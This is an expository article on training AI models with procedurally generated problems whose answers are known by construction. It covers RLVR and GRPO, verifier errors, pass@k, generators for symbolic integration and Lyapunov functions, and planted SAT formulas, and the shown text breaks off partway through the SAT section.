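# Training AI on generated tasks whose answers are known by construction

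## How a problem can come with its answer already known

Procedurally generated training tasks are practice problems for machine-learning models that are produced by a computer program. The program, called a generator, samples individual problems, called instances, and usually has settings for their size and difficulty. Often it can also establish the correct answer before any person or model has tried to solve the problem. Such an answer is known by construction, meaning that the way the problem was made guarantees that the answer is correct.

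The technique matters mostly for the later training of large language models, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), the model writes its own attempts, and a program called a verifier checks whether each one is correct and sets the reward accordingly. Both methods need many correct answers, which are expensive to obtain. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the reliance on human-written question-answer pairs and scraped web pages as a bottleneck. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. A generator only has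 to be written once and can then produce unlimited problems. Whether practising on them gives a model a general ability or only skill at one program's output is a separate and harder question.

### Learning from a group of attempts

In the common form of RLVR, the model makes several attempts at the same problem without being shown a solution, and the training algorithm compares their rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

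Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, also divides by the spread of the rewards. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, it computes an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single correct attempt among eight would get 2.65, so correct attempts get a larger advantage when they are rarer.

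If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples extra problems and discards those where this happens. Adding that step raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 42% to 50%. If a generator has a difficulty setting, another remedy is adjusting the difficulty to try to produce problems that the model solves some of the time.

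If the stored answer is wrong and three of the six failed attempts happen to match it, the same arithmetic gives those three an advantage of 1.29 and the two correct attempts −0.77. Training then moves the model away from the right method.

Researchers have disagreed about how much it matters whether the answers used in training are correct. Several papers reported that models trained on wrong answers did nearly as well as models trained on right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on wrong answers only. It scored 8.5% to 10% lower than the same model trained on correct answers, depending on the set of competition problems.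 When a tenth of the answers were wrong, the loss was 1.5%. Training on random integers instead of answers gave the worst result and left the model below its starting point. These figures come from a single base model, so the size of the losses may differ for other models, but they weaken the strongest evidence that answer quality hardly matters.

### Grading with the answer in hand

A grader that has the answer needs far less ability than the model it grades. For a hard counting problem, a few lines of code can check whether the model's answer equals the known integer, even though that code couldn't solve the problem.

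Having a reference answer helps even when the grader is itself a language model. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of models 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct, and compared the models' judgments with those of human annotators. Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, judged 92.0% of the answers correctly with the reference answer and 74.4% without it. Qwen3-235B, nearly sixty times as large, reached only 80.15% without the reference.

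Some models grade poorly even with the reference answer. The smallest model in the comparison, with a billion parameters, did worse than chance with or without it. On 1,000 cases that the researchers chose because strong graders disagreed about them, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 72.4% with the reference. Graders made mistakes when answers differed from the reference in form, such as a list of values in a different order or an algebraic expression that the solver had not simplified.

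Language models used as judges can also be swayed by other models' answers and by their own training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but misjudged after reading other models' wrong solutions. The paper proposes having the judge write its own answer first and then grade with that answer in view, which helps only when the judge's answer is right. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that model judges often depart from the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training. That experiment used deliberately swapped reference answers, so it probably overstates the problem with ordinary ones. Still, a plain comparison program avoids the problem, which is a good reason to use one wherever the form of the answer allows it. *DAPO* rewrote its mathematics problems to make their answers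 easier to compare. Where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asks for the integer $a+b+c$. Someone writing a generator can choose a convenient form from the start.

### Four routes to a known answer

In forward generation, the generator samples a problem and a reliable program computes the answer. In a sorting task, for example, the generator draws the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4, and a sorting routine returns 2, 4, 7, 9, which becomes the stored answer. Zeng and colleagues compare training a model on tasks that a program already does perfectly to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand. Only the environment may run programs, so the model has to practise the reasoning.

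Backward construction starts with an answer and derives a problem from it. For example, differentiating $x^2 \sin x$ gives $2x \sin x + x^2 \cos x$. The problem is then to integrate that expression, and the original function is the answer. Differentiation follows fixed rules, so the problem and its answer can be produced without doing any integration.

A planted solution is a known answer built into a constraint problem, which sets conditions that any solution must meet. Zeng and colleagues plant Hamiltonian paths, which are routes through a network of one-way arrows that visit every point exactly once. With four points, their generator might shuffle them into the order 2, 0, 3, 1, draw the arrows 2→0, 0→3 and 3→1, and then add more arrows at random. The finished network is certain to contain a Hamiltonian path, so the generator never has to search for one, which can be extremely hard in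 a large network.

A third method is to start with a complete object and hide part of it. A Sudoku generator can take a solved grid, shuffle it in ways that keep it valid (such as swapping two rows within the same band or exchanging all the 3s and 5s), and blank out some of the cells. The full shuffled grid is a correct solution to the resulting puzzle.

The remaining route is to run code that a model wrote. The model proposes a short program and an input, and an interpreter, the software that executes code, runs the program on that input. Suppose the program reverses a word and keeps every second letter, starting with the first. Given "planet", it returns "tnl", and the training problem is to work out that output. The answer is correct even if the model misunderstood its own program, because the answer comes from the interpreter.

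Forward generation is limited to problems that some program can already solve in reasonable time. Building backward and masking don't have this limit because they don't need a solver, so they can in principle produce problems that neither programs nor people could solve.

### Answers on a weaker footing

Some problems have a reliable check but no known answer. When a generator draws the arrows of a large network at random, without planting a path, a program can still test any proposed path instantly, but nobody knows whether a path exists. If none does, every attempt fails, and a group of failures provides no training signal. *ReSyn* (2026) trains on pairs of a question and a verifier, with no stored answer. The verifier can provide perfectly accurate rewards, but the pair alone doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

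A pseudo-label is an answer that is treated as correct because a model produced it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) lists several ways to get rewards without any outside answer, including majority voting over a model's attempts and letting the model judge itself. Majority voting works when the most common answer is right, but when that answer is wrong, training strengthens the mistake. Zhu and Kang saw a similar effect in their experiment, where a model had produced the wrong answers. Average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers, which they attribute to the model exploiting flawed tendencies it already had.

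Human answer keys are often good, but their quality varies a great deal with the subject. A key for arithmetic would have far fewer errors than one for the database language SQL. Zhu and Kang checked by hand 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of English questions paired with SQL queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). The errors arise because everyday language is ambiguous and because the right query depends on the details of the data. Across five base models, training on the original 600 examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

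### What the guarantee rests on

Zeng and colleagues use "environment" to mean a problem template, a generator and a verifier packaged together for reinforcement learning. If any of these parts has a fault, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the idea behind the construction is sound.

The generator's code has to be correct. For example, a sorting routine that treats numbers as text puts 10 before 9, which makes the stored answer wrong for a large share of the instances. Unlike the scattered mistakes of human annotators, a bug recurs every time its conditions occur. The problem statement also has to match the code. If the template asks for the numbers "in order" and the program sorts them from smallest to largest, a model that lists them from largest to smallest gets no reward, even though its answer is a valid reading of the question.

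Finally, the verifier has to accept every valid answer and no invalid one. In the terms of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a wrong answer that earns a reward is a false positive, and a correct answer that earns none is a false negative. A stored answer invites false negatives, and a small Sudoku shows how. In this version each row, each column and each 2×2 corner block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The generator starts from the grid in the middle and blanks out four cells:

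```
puzzle        stored answer    another solution
. . 3 4       1 2 3 4          2 1 3 4
3 4 1 2       3 4 1 2          3 4 1 2
. . 4 3       2 1 4 3          1 2 4 3
4 3 2 1       4 3 2 1          4 3 2 1
```

Both completions obey every rule, but a verifier that compares attempts with the stored grid rejects the one on the right. If eight attempts split evenly between the two, all eight are correct, yet four get an advantage of +1 and four get −1. The model can't tell from the clues which grid the generator started from, so these opposing updates should roughly cancel over many puzzles. They still add noise, and the model appears to fail half the time on a puzzle it has mastered.

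Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by checking answers against the rules of Sudoku instead of the stored grid. The alternative is to run a solver after blanking the cells and discard any puzzle with more than one completion, but this requires the solver that masking had made unnecessary. Collections of ordinary mathematics problems have the same defect. In the data that Zhu and Kang examined, 9.0% of the supposedly wrong answers were for problems with several valid answers, only one of which was in the key.

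This difficulty is greater for programming tasks, because countless different programs do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore argued for running a model's program on tests rather than comparing it with a reference solution. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Tests carry the opposite risk of false positives, because a faulty program can pass all of them.

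Having a strong model write the environments still takes care. When Zeng and colleagues tried it, they had trouble getting unambiguous templates, reliable generators, and verifiers that handled varied model outputs, and they wrote all 400 of their environments by hand.

### Counting successes: pass@k

A model's score on a test set is usually the share of problems it gets right in one try. Many papers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues made pass@k standard for code. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

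Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of ten problems. On two problems all eight attempts succeed, on three problems two of the eight do, and on five problems none do. Then pass@1 is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 10, or 27.5%, and pass@8 is 50%. If training makes the model succeed every time on the three middle problems and changes nothing else, pass@1 rises to 50% while pass@8 stays at 50%. The model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it hasn't solved any new ones.

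For values of k below the number of samples, Chen and colleagues give an estimator. With $n$ samples for a problem, $c$ of them correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. For two successes in eight and k = 4, it gives 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The tempting shortcut of computing $1-(1-0.25)^4$ gives 68%, and it comes out too low on average.

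*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k at large k to measure which problems a model can solve at all, and reports that base models without RLVR training already produce correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts. If so, RLVR mostly makes existing successes more frequent. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found more mixed results. On AIME problems, the base model overtook the trained 7-billion-parameter model as k grew, while the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On synthetic zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out from clues who lives in which house and owns what, training increased the range of problems both models could solve. The suggested reason is that base models have probably seen fewer such puzzles than mathematics problems. If so,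 RLVR would have more room to improve models on generated tasks.

Both papers warn that the measure depends on sampling settings and that, at large k, lucky guesses begin to count as solutions. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one at least once about 64% of the time. Checking the reasoning by hand, or using tasks whose answers are hard to guess, guards against lucky guesses.

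### Five levels of transfer

Transfer is improvement on problems other than those a model trained on. It can be divided into five levels by how much the new problems differ from the training problems. The examples assume a model trained on 4×4 Sudoku.

| Level | Test problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New instances | Fresh output of the training generator at the same settings | 4×4 grids the model has not seen |
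| 2. Harder settings | Output of the same generator beyond the range used in training | 9×9 grids |
| 3. Held-out generators | Output of a generator used only for testing | Hamiltonian paths |
| 4. Benchmarks written by people | Examinations and test sets from outside the generator's world | AIME problems |
| 5. Practical work | Tasks that somebody needs done | Repairing a fault in a company's software |

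Success at level 1 shows little more than that the model hasn't memorised the answers, since a trick that works only on 4×4 grids would also pass. Level 3 tests vary widely. Stojanovski and colleagues test on held-out tasks from the same subject as the training tasks and, separately, on tasks from other subjects, which are further from what the model trained on. Zeng and colleagues reserve 50 of their environments for testing. Some of these may still closely resemble a training environment, because one author may write many generators in similar ways.

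Levels 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Zeng and colleagues describe transfer to "real-world reasoning benchmarks", by which they mean competition mathematics, coding problems and logic questions. These are exam problems with clear statements and checkable answers, both of which practical work often lacks.

A gain at level 4 also needs a suitable comparison. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, a model trained only on wrong answers beat the base model at pass@1, and training with a reward for putting any answer in the requested box did as well or better. At higher k, the model trained on wrong answers fell behind the base model by up to 6.1%. Part of a rise in a benchmark score can therefore come from learning how to present an answer, and a control run with a format-only reward separates that part from the rest.

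## Symbolic integration: making the problem by differentiating the answer

Differentiating a formula is routine, but integrating one can take ingenuity. Often the integral has no formula in terms of the usual functions, as with $e^{x^2}$. The Risch algorithm, which underlies modern integration software, takes more than 100 pages to describe in full.

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) used this imbalance to train a neural network on about 80 million integrals. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) credits them with the first use of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to carry out symbolic computations directly. Their transformer was small and trained only on generated problems, without any text, so its results show fairly directly what it learned from those problems.

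The model performs integration as a kind of translation, from the integrand (the function to integrate) to its integral. Both are written as a row of symbols with each operation in front of the things it applies to, so 2 + 3x becomes "+ 2 × 3 x". The model can produce several candidate integrals through beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step. With a beam of 50, it produces 50 candidates. A program differentiates each one, and the problem counts as solved if any derivative matches the integrand.

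### Three ways to produce an integral

All three generators begin with random formulas of up to 15 operations. The formulas are built from the variable x, the nonzero integers from −5 to 5, the four arithmetic operations, and 15 functions such as exp, log, sin and arctan.

The forward generator draws a random function and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas exactly). Given $x(x+4)/(x+2)$, SymPy returns $x^2/2 + 2x - 4\log(x+2)$, and the generator adds the pair to the training set. When SymPy finds no integral, the generator discards the function. Lample and Charton made 20 million pairs this way. The method is slow because large formulas take a long time to integrate.

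The backward generator differentiates a random function. If it draws $x\tan(e^x/x)$, the problem is to integrate

$$\tan\left(\frac{e^x}{x}\right) + \frac{(x-1)\,e^x}{x\cos^2(e^x/x)}$$

Differentiation takes almost no time even for very long formulas, and this generator supplied 40 million pairs.

The third generator uses integration by parts. If $F$ and $G$ are functions with derivatives $f$ and $g$, then

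$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG$$

The generator draws random functions $F$ and $G$, with derivatives $f$ and $g$, and checks whether its collection already contains the integral of $fG$. If it does, integration by parts gives the integral of $Fg$. For example, take $F = x$ and $G = -\cos x$. Then $f = 1$ and $g = \sin x$, so $fG$ is $-\cos x$, whose integral is $-\sin x$. The formula gives $-x\cos x + \sin x$ as the integral of $x\sin x$. This new pair joins the collection and helps to produce others. Lample and Charton obtained another 20 million pairs this way.

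They added this generator because the backward one almost never produces simple problems like $x^3\sin x$. The integral of that function is

$$-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x$$

and the backward generator would have to draw exactly this formula as its answer. Differentiating the terms one at a time shows why a near miss won't do:

| Term of the answer | Its derivative |
|---|---|
| $-x^3\cos x$ | $x^3\sin x - 3x^2\cos x$ |
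| $3x^2\sin x$ | $3x^2\cos x + 6x\sin x$ |
| $6x\cos x$ | $-6x\sin x + 6\cos x$ |
| $-6\sin x$ | $-6\cos x$ |

Differentiating each term leaves a remainder that the next one cancels, until only $x^3\sin x$ is left. If the last coefficient were 5 instead of 6, the problem would be $x^3\sin x + \cos x$. The answer has 15 operations, and the generator can't draw the number 6 directly, so it would have to form it from a combination such as 2 × 3. Lample and Charton put the number of possible formulas at about $10^{34}$, so 40 million draws have practically no chance of producing this one. Integration by parts reaches it in three short steps, from the integral of $\sin x$ to those of $x\sin x$, $x^2\cos x$ and finally $x^3\sin x$.

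### What the model learned about the generators

The generators produce problems and answers of very different lengths. Forward problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. Backward problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21. Problems generated with integration by parts averaged 17.5 symbols and their answers 26.

Backward problems are long because of the chain rule. The function $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$ takes five symbols, but its derivative takes 17, because it is a product of four cosines, three of which have sines nested inside them. Forward problems are short because SymPy can rarely integrate long random functions, so mostly short ones are kept. Their integrals tend to have several terms.

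To see whether a model trained on one generator could handle another's problems, Lample and Charton trained four models on different mixtures and tested each on all three kinds. These are the shares solved with a beam of 50:

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
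| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Each model is nearly perfect on fresh problems from its own generator, but both single-generator models fail on most problems from the opposite generator. This is a mild test of transfer, since only the program that produces the problems has changed and the task is still integration, with the same functions and notation.

Lample and Charton explain the failures by length. A model trained on backward problems learns that integrating makes an expression shorter, which is true of nearly all its training examples but false for forward problems. It therefore fails on functions as simple as $x^5\sin x$, whose integral is long. The forward-trained model's 88.9% on by-parts problems, in the top row, supports this explanation, because those problems also come from a different generator but are short like forward problems. However, Lample and Charton did not compare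 forward and backward problems of matched length, so other differences between the generators may also play a part.

Adding by-parts examples to the backward data raised the score on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%. This gain is transfer, since the training data still contained no forward examples. The score rose further to 94.3% when the training data included forward problems, so that increase doesn't count as transfer.

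A model's near-perfect scores on problems from its own generator may partly reflect overlap between the training and test sets. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) cites an analysis by Piotrowski and colleagues, who replaced every coefficient with the same placeholder and looked for problems that appeared in both sets. Only 35% of the forward problems, 75% of the backward ones and 24% of the by-parts ones were unique, so many test problems were training problems with different coefficients. Overlap can't explain the whole result, because even if all the forward-trained model's errors fell on the unique 35%, it would still have solved about 89% of them.

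### The comparison with Mathematica

The paper became well known for a different result, in which Lample and Charton compared their model with three commercial systems on 500 integration problems. Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The model solved 98.4% with a single candidate answer and 99.6% with ten, usually in less than a second. With three minutes per problem, Mathematica solved 84.6% and ran out of time on 1.6%, so even unlimited time could not have raised its score above 86.2%.

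All 500 problems came from the backward generator, which had also produced half of the model's training data. Lample and Charton left out forward problems because a computer algebra system had already solved all of them. They also didn't run the comparison on their by-parts problems, which are short and don't depend on a solver.

One of the problems that Mathematica missed shows what the backward generator favours. The integrand was

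$$\frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}$$

The polynomial under the root equals $1 - (4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)^2$, and when Lample and Charton rewrote it that way, Mathematica solved the problem at once. The integral is the arcsine of the bracketed polynomial. A generator that differentiates random formulas often produces arcsine derivatives with expanded polynomials, so the model was trained on many of them.

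Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work within weeks. *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019) called it an impressive accomplishment but considered the claim to outperform Mathematica very much overstated. In his view, the comparison established that the model is better at integrating enormously complex functions of x whose integrals are much smaller and contain only small whole numbers. The makers of Mathematica had little reason to concentrate on such problems.

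Data from Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, support his point. Its test suite grew partly out of users' bug reports and requests. Barket and colleagues examined the 8,174 problems in it where both the integrand and the integral are elementary, meaning that they use only the ordinary functions. The integrands had 2.6 operands on average and the integrals 6.5. The problems that users care about thus seem to have the shape of forward problems. A model trained only on backward problems solved 27.5% of forward ones.

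Davis also listed kinds of problem that the test left out. His best example is

$$\int \left(\sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x})\right) dx$$

The integrand looks complicated but always equals 1, so the integral is x. Neither backward generation nor integration by parts can produce such a problem, because both simplify their output, and the forward generator could produce it only by chance. Charton told Davis that the system did no simplification before integrating and could not have solved problems of this kind. It also could not integrate $1/(x^2+a^2)$, where a is an unspecified constant, although calculus students learn to do so.

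Davis also worries that the problems carry traces of the software that made them. The derivative of $f(g(h(x)))$ is a product of three factors, and a differentiation program will probably write them in the same order every time. A model trained and tested on such output might depend on that order without anyone noticing. Davis presents this as untested, and Lample and Charton report no experiment on it.

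Davis's remaining objection is that the model always gives an answer. If a backward problem is changed slightly, the new function almost certainly has no elementary integral, yet the model will still give an answer, where Mathematica would return none or run out of time. Lample and Charton catch these errors by differentiating each candidate, so the objection applies more to the model alone than to the model with its checker. Davis replies that the check needs a powerful simplifier to decide whether two complicated formulas are equal. Mathematicians developed those simplifiers by hand over fifty years, so the neural network depends on the software it supposedly outperforms.

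Later work suggests that the ranking depends on the choice of problems. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight trained models and reported 99.79% on its own test set. Mathematica scored 98.30% on the same set, compared with 84% on the 2019 problems.

### Integrals that SymPy could not find

The cross-test has a more encouraging side. SymPy solves only about 30% of the backward test problems, so the forward generator's supply of answers was quite limited. The forward-trained model had never seen an integral that SymPy couldn't find, yet it solved some of them. One was

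$$x^2(\tan^2 x + 1) + 2x\tan x + 1$$

whose integral is $x^2\tan x + x$. The model had therefore learned something about integration that carried over to problems outside its source's reach. Lample and Charton give examples of such successes rather than a rate, and with 17.2% on the backward problems, the model remained well behind SymPy overall. But forward generation does not necessarily limit a trained model to what the solver can do, even though it limits the training data.

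### More varied integrals

If a model picks up the habits of its generator, one remedy is a generator with fewer habits. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, point out another kind of problem that backward generation tends to miss. Differentiating $1/\log x + 1/\log^2 x$ gives

$$-\frac{1}{x\log^2 x} - \frac{2}{x\log^3 x}$$

where the logarithm in each denominator has a power of at least two. A term with the plain logarithm, $1/(x\log x)$, appears only if the answer includes $\log(\log x)$, and a random formula will seldom include the right extra logarithm.

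Their generator puts it there on purpose. By a theorem of Liouville, any elementary integral consists of a part built from the same ingredients as the integrand, plus constant multiples of logarithms. The generator follows this pattern. It first draws a fraction, say $(\log x + 1)/\log^2 x$, which is the same function as before. It then adds logarithms of the factors in the denominator, here $\log(\log x)$, and sometimes other logarithms as well. Finally, it differentiates the sum and puts the result over a common denominator:

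$$\frac{\log^2 x - \log x - 2}{x\log^3 x}$$

This is still backward construction, and the correctness of the answer still depends on differentiation. But the problems are more varied because the answers follow the form that integrals take. In a sample of 100,000, Barket and colleagues found no two integrands that were the same apart from their coefficients. Using a common denominator also shortens the integrands and lengthens the integrals, which reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. No existing generator fills the gap between these problems and the forward ones, and Davis's disguised 1 is still as unlikely to be generated as before. The study compares the generators' output without training a model on it, so it doesn't show how much the added variety would improve transfer.

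### Lyapunov functions: hiding how the problem was made

Charton later applied backward construction to a problem with no general method of solution. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers to show that dynamical systems are stable. A dynamical system is a set of equations for how some quantities change from moment to moment, and it is stable if it stays near its resting point whenever it starts close enough. One way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, which behaves rather like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system runs. For a system $\dot{x} = f(x)$, where the dot means rate of change, the last condition on a Lyapunov function $V$ is

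$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, so the condition means that $V$ never increases as the system moves. Mathematicians have known since 1892 that such a function guarantees stability, but they can find one systematically only in special cases.

Going backward, the generator draws $V$ first and then needs a system that never moves uphill on it. Moving straight downhill, $f = -\nabla V$, meets this requirement, but it lets the solver recover $V$ just by integrating the equations, which is a much easier problem. Alfarano and colleagues therefore disguise the downhill motion in two ways. They multiply its components by random nonnegative functions, and they add random motion perpendicular to the gradient, which leaves $V$ unchanged. For some hard problems, researchers have proved limits on what any efficient generator can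 produce, which the next section covers.

A small case shows how this works. Let $V = x^2 + y^2$, so that moving straight downhill means $\dot{x} = -2x$ and $\dot{y} = -2y$. Multiply the second component by $x^2$. The direction $(-y, x)$ is always at right angles to the gradient, so $3x$ times it can be added, giving

$$\dot{x} = -2x - 3xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -2x^2y + 3x^2$$

Along this system's trajectories, $V$ changes at the rate $-4x^2 - 4x^2y^2$, which is never positive. The construction guarantees the answer, but it is no longer obvious from the equations.

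Small details can still reveal the answer. If the sideways directions have length one, as is usual in mathematics, the length of the gradient appears in the equations, and a model could learn to work back from it to the answer. Alfarano and colleagues chose other directions to prevent this. They compare the problem to generating a polynomial from its roots. The factored form $2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7)$ shows the answers 3, 5 and 7, so the generator has to multiply it out before giving it to the model.

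To test transfer, they drew random polynomial systems with two or three equations and kept those for which an existing solver could find a Lyapunov function. A model trained only on backward polynomial systems solved 73% of them, and one trained on backward non-polynomial systems solved 75%. The corresponding figure for integration was 27.5%. Transfer in the other direction was poor again. Models trained on forward data solved 10% to 15% of the backward problems, possibly because their training sets were much smaller.

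Alfarano and colleagues read too much into the high scores when they conclude that the models were not just inverting the generator. They argue that a model that did so would have scored close to zero, but the backward-trained integration model scored well above zero on forward problems despite a clear bias from its generator. The way they made the data probably explains the high scores better. Apart from a simplification at the end, the random multipliers and sideways motion can produce a very wide range of the systems that have a given $V$, and the model trained on the most varied data did slightly better. The task may also help, since a stable system has infinitely many Lyapunov functions and the verifier accepts any of them, while an integral is unique apart from a constant. The test systems were also at the small end of the training range, which went up to five equations.

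The same models did much worse on another forward-generated test set, scoring 35% and 24%. The answers in this set were barrier functions, which can also be zero away from the resting point. Adding 300 forward-generated barrier examples to the million backward-generated examples raised the first model's score from 35% to 89%, and adding just 30 raised it to 61%. The 300 examples also raised its score on the ordinary Lyapunov test from 73% to 83%. The model is unlikely to have learned a new method from so few examples. More likely, it already had most of what it needed and had to adjust to a different kind of answer.

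Finally, the researchers tried random systems that no solver had selected in advance, removing only those that were obviously unstable. On polynomial systems with two to five equations, the mixed model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, while the best existing tool found one for 2.1%. On non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm exists, a similar model found one for 12.7%. Most random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so the unsolved systems can't all be counted as failures. The solved systems came from neither generator and a verifier accepted the answers, which makes these results stronger evidence of a usable skill than Lample and Charton's 500 backward problems. Training on 1,000 of the model's own verified discoveries then raised the share of systems solved from 9.6% to 11.9% on a fresh set of polynomial systems.

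### First integrals: the old comparison again

A first integral is a quantity that stays constant while a system changes, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Lample and Charton had already used such quantities to produce differential equations. They started with a solution, such as $y = x\log(c/x)$, and solved it for the constant to get $xe^{y/x} = c$. Since the left side is constant, its derivative is zero, and simplifying that equation gives the problem $xy' - y + x = 0$.

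In *FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the answer is the constant quantity itself. The generator draws a quantity $V$ and one equation of a two-equation system, then works out the other equation. For $V = x^2 + y$ to stay constant, $2x\dot{x} + \dot{y}$ must be zero, so choosing $\dot{x} = xy$ gives $\dot{y} = -2x^2y$. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, on 400,000 pairs of a system and its constant quantity, then applied reinforcement learning.

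With 70 candidates per problem, the best version solved 74.7% of an ordinary test set and 63.7% of a hard one. Mathematica solved 74.0% and 23.3%. Both test sets came from the backward generator, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2019. Mathematica also had a harder task, because it had to find the system's general solution, which for two equations amounts to two independent first integrals, while FISolver needed only one.

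A comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large general-purpose model from 2025, also looks uneven. DeepSeek had no special training on these problems and solved 42.8% of the hard set in a single attempt. FISolver solved 63.7% with 70 candidates per problem, but 33.5% with five. Its advantage therefore comes from generating many short answers with little compute and using a verifier to pick out the right one.

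This advantage can disappear under reinforcement learning. When Zhong and colleagues rewarded only fully correct answers on ordinary problems, the score with five candidates rose from 43.2% to 45.1%, but the score with 70 candidates fell from 72.7% to 49.5%. They attribute the fall to the model concentrating on a few patterns, which made its candidates mostly alike. Partial reward for answers that resembled the reference avoided the problem, and the score with 70 candidates instead rose slightly, to 74.2%.

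Transfer to forward-generated problems was weak. Zhong and colleagues collected equations from one family of rational second-order equations and solved them with a specialised program called InSyDE. The basic FISolver did poorly on these equations because its training answers had at most six operations, while InSyDE's answers often had dozens. They then trained a second model on about 2,000 of InSyDE's answers to write similar-looking quantities, and ran the backward generator on its output. A solver trained on the resulting 340,000 pairs reached 28.4%. Mixing in 7,000 forward examples brought it to 35.4%, a much smaller gain than Alfarano and colleagues got from 300. A quantity that looks like one of InSyDE's answers will usually lead back to an equation outside the family in the test, which probably explains the difference.

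## Planted logic formulas: when a hidden answer is hard to find

In Lample and Charton's backward generator, the length of a problem revealed part of its answer. Logic formulas with a planted solution leak information in a similar way, and a short counting argument gives the exact amount. Computer scientists have tried to prevent this since the 1980s, at first to test solving programs and build cryptography, and more recently to train models.

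The formulas consist of variables, each true or false, and clauses such as "x or not y or z". A clause holds if at least one of its parts, called literals, is true, so this one fails only when x is false, y is true and z is false. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause hold. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the clauses, but finding one that works can be very hard, since n variables have $2^n$ possible assignments. SAT is NP-complete even with three literals per clause, which means that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions a program can check efficiently. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

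Forward generation needs a solver, so it works here only for formulas of modest size. Almost all large random formulas have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable, almost none do above it, and the hardest ones lie near that boundary. A planting generator instead picks a random assignment and then draws only clauses that the assignment satisfies.

### Why the simplest planting leaks

For any three variables there are eight sign patterns, depending on which of them the clause negates. The hidden assignment violates exactly one pattern, the one that makes all three literals false. The simplest generator chooses evenly among the other seven:

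| True literals in the clause | Sign patterns | True literals in total | False literals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 7 | 12 | 9 |

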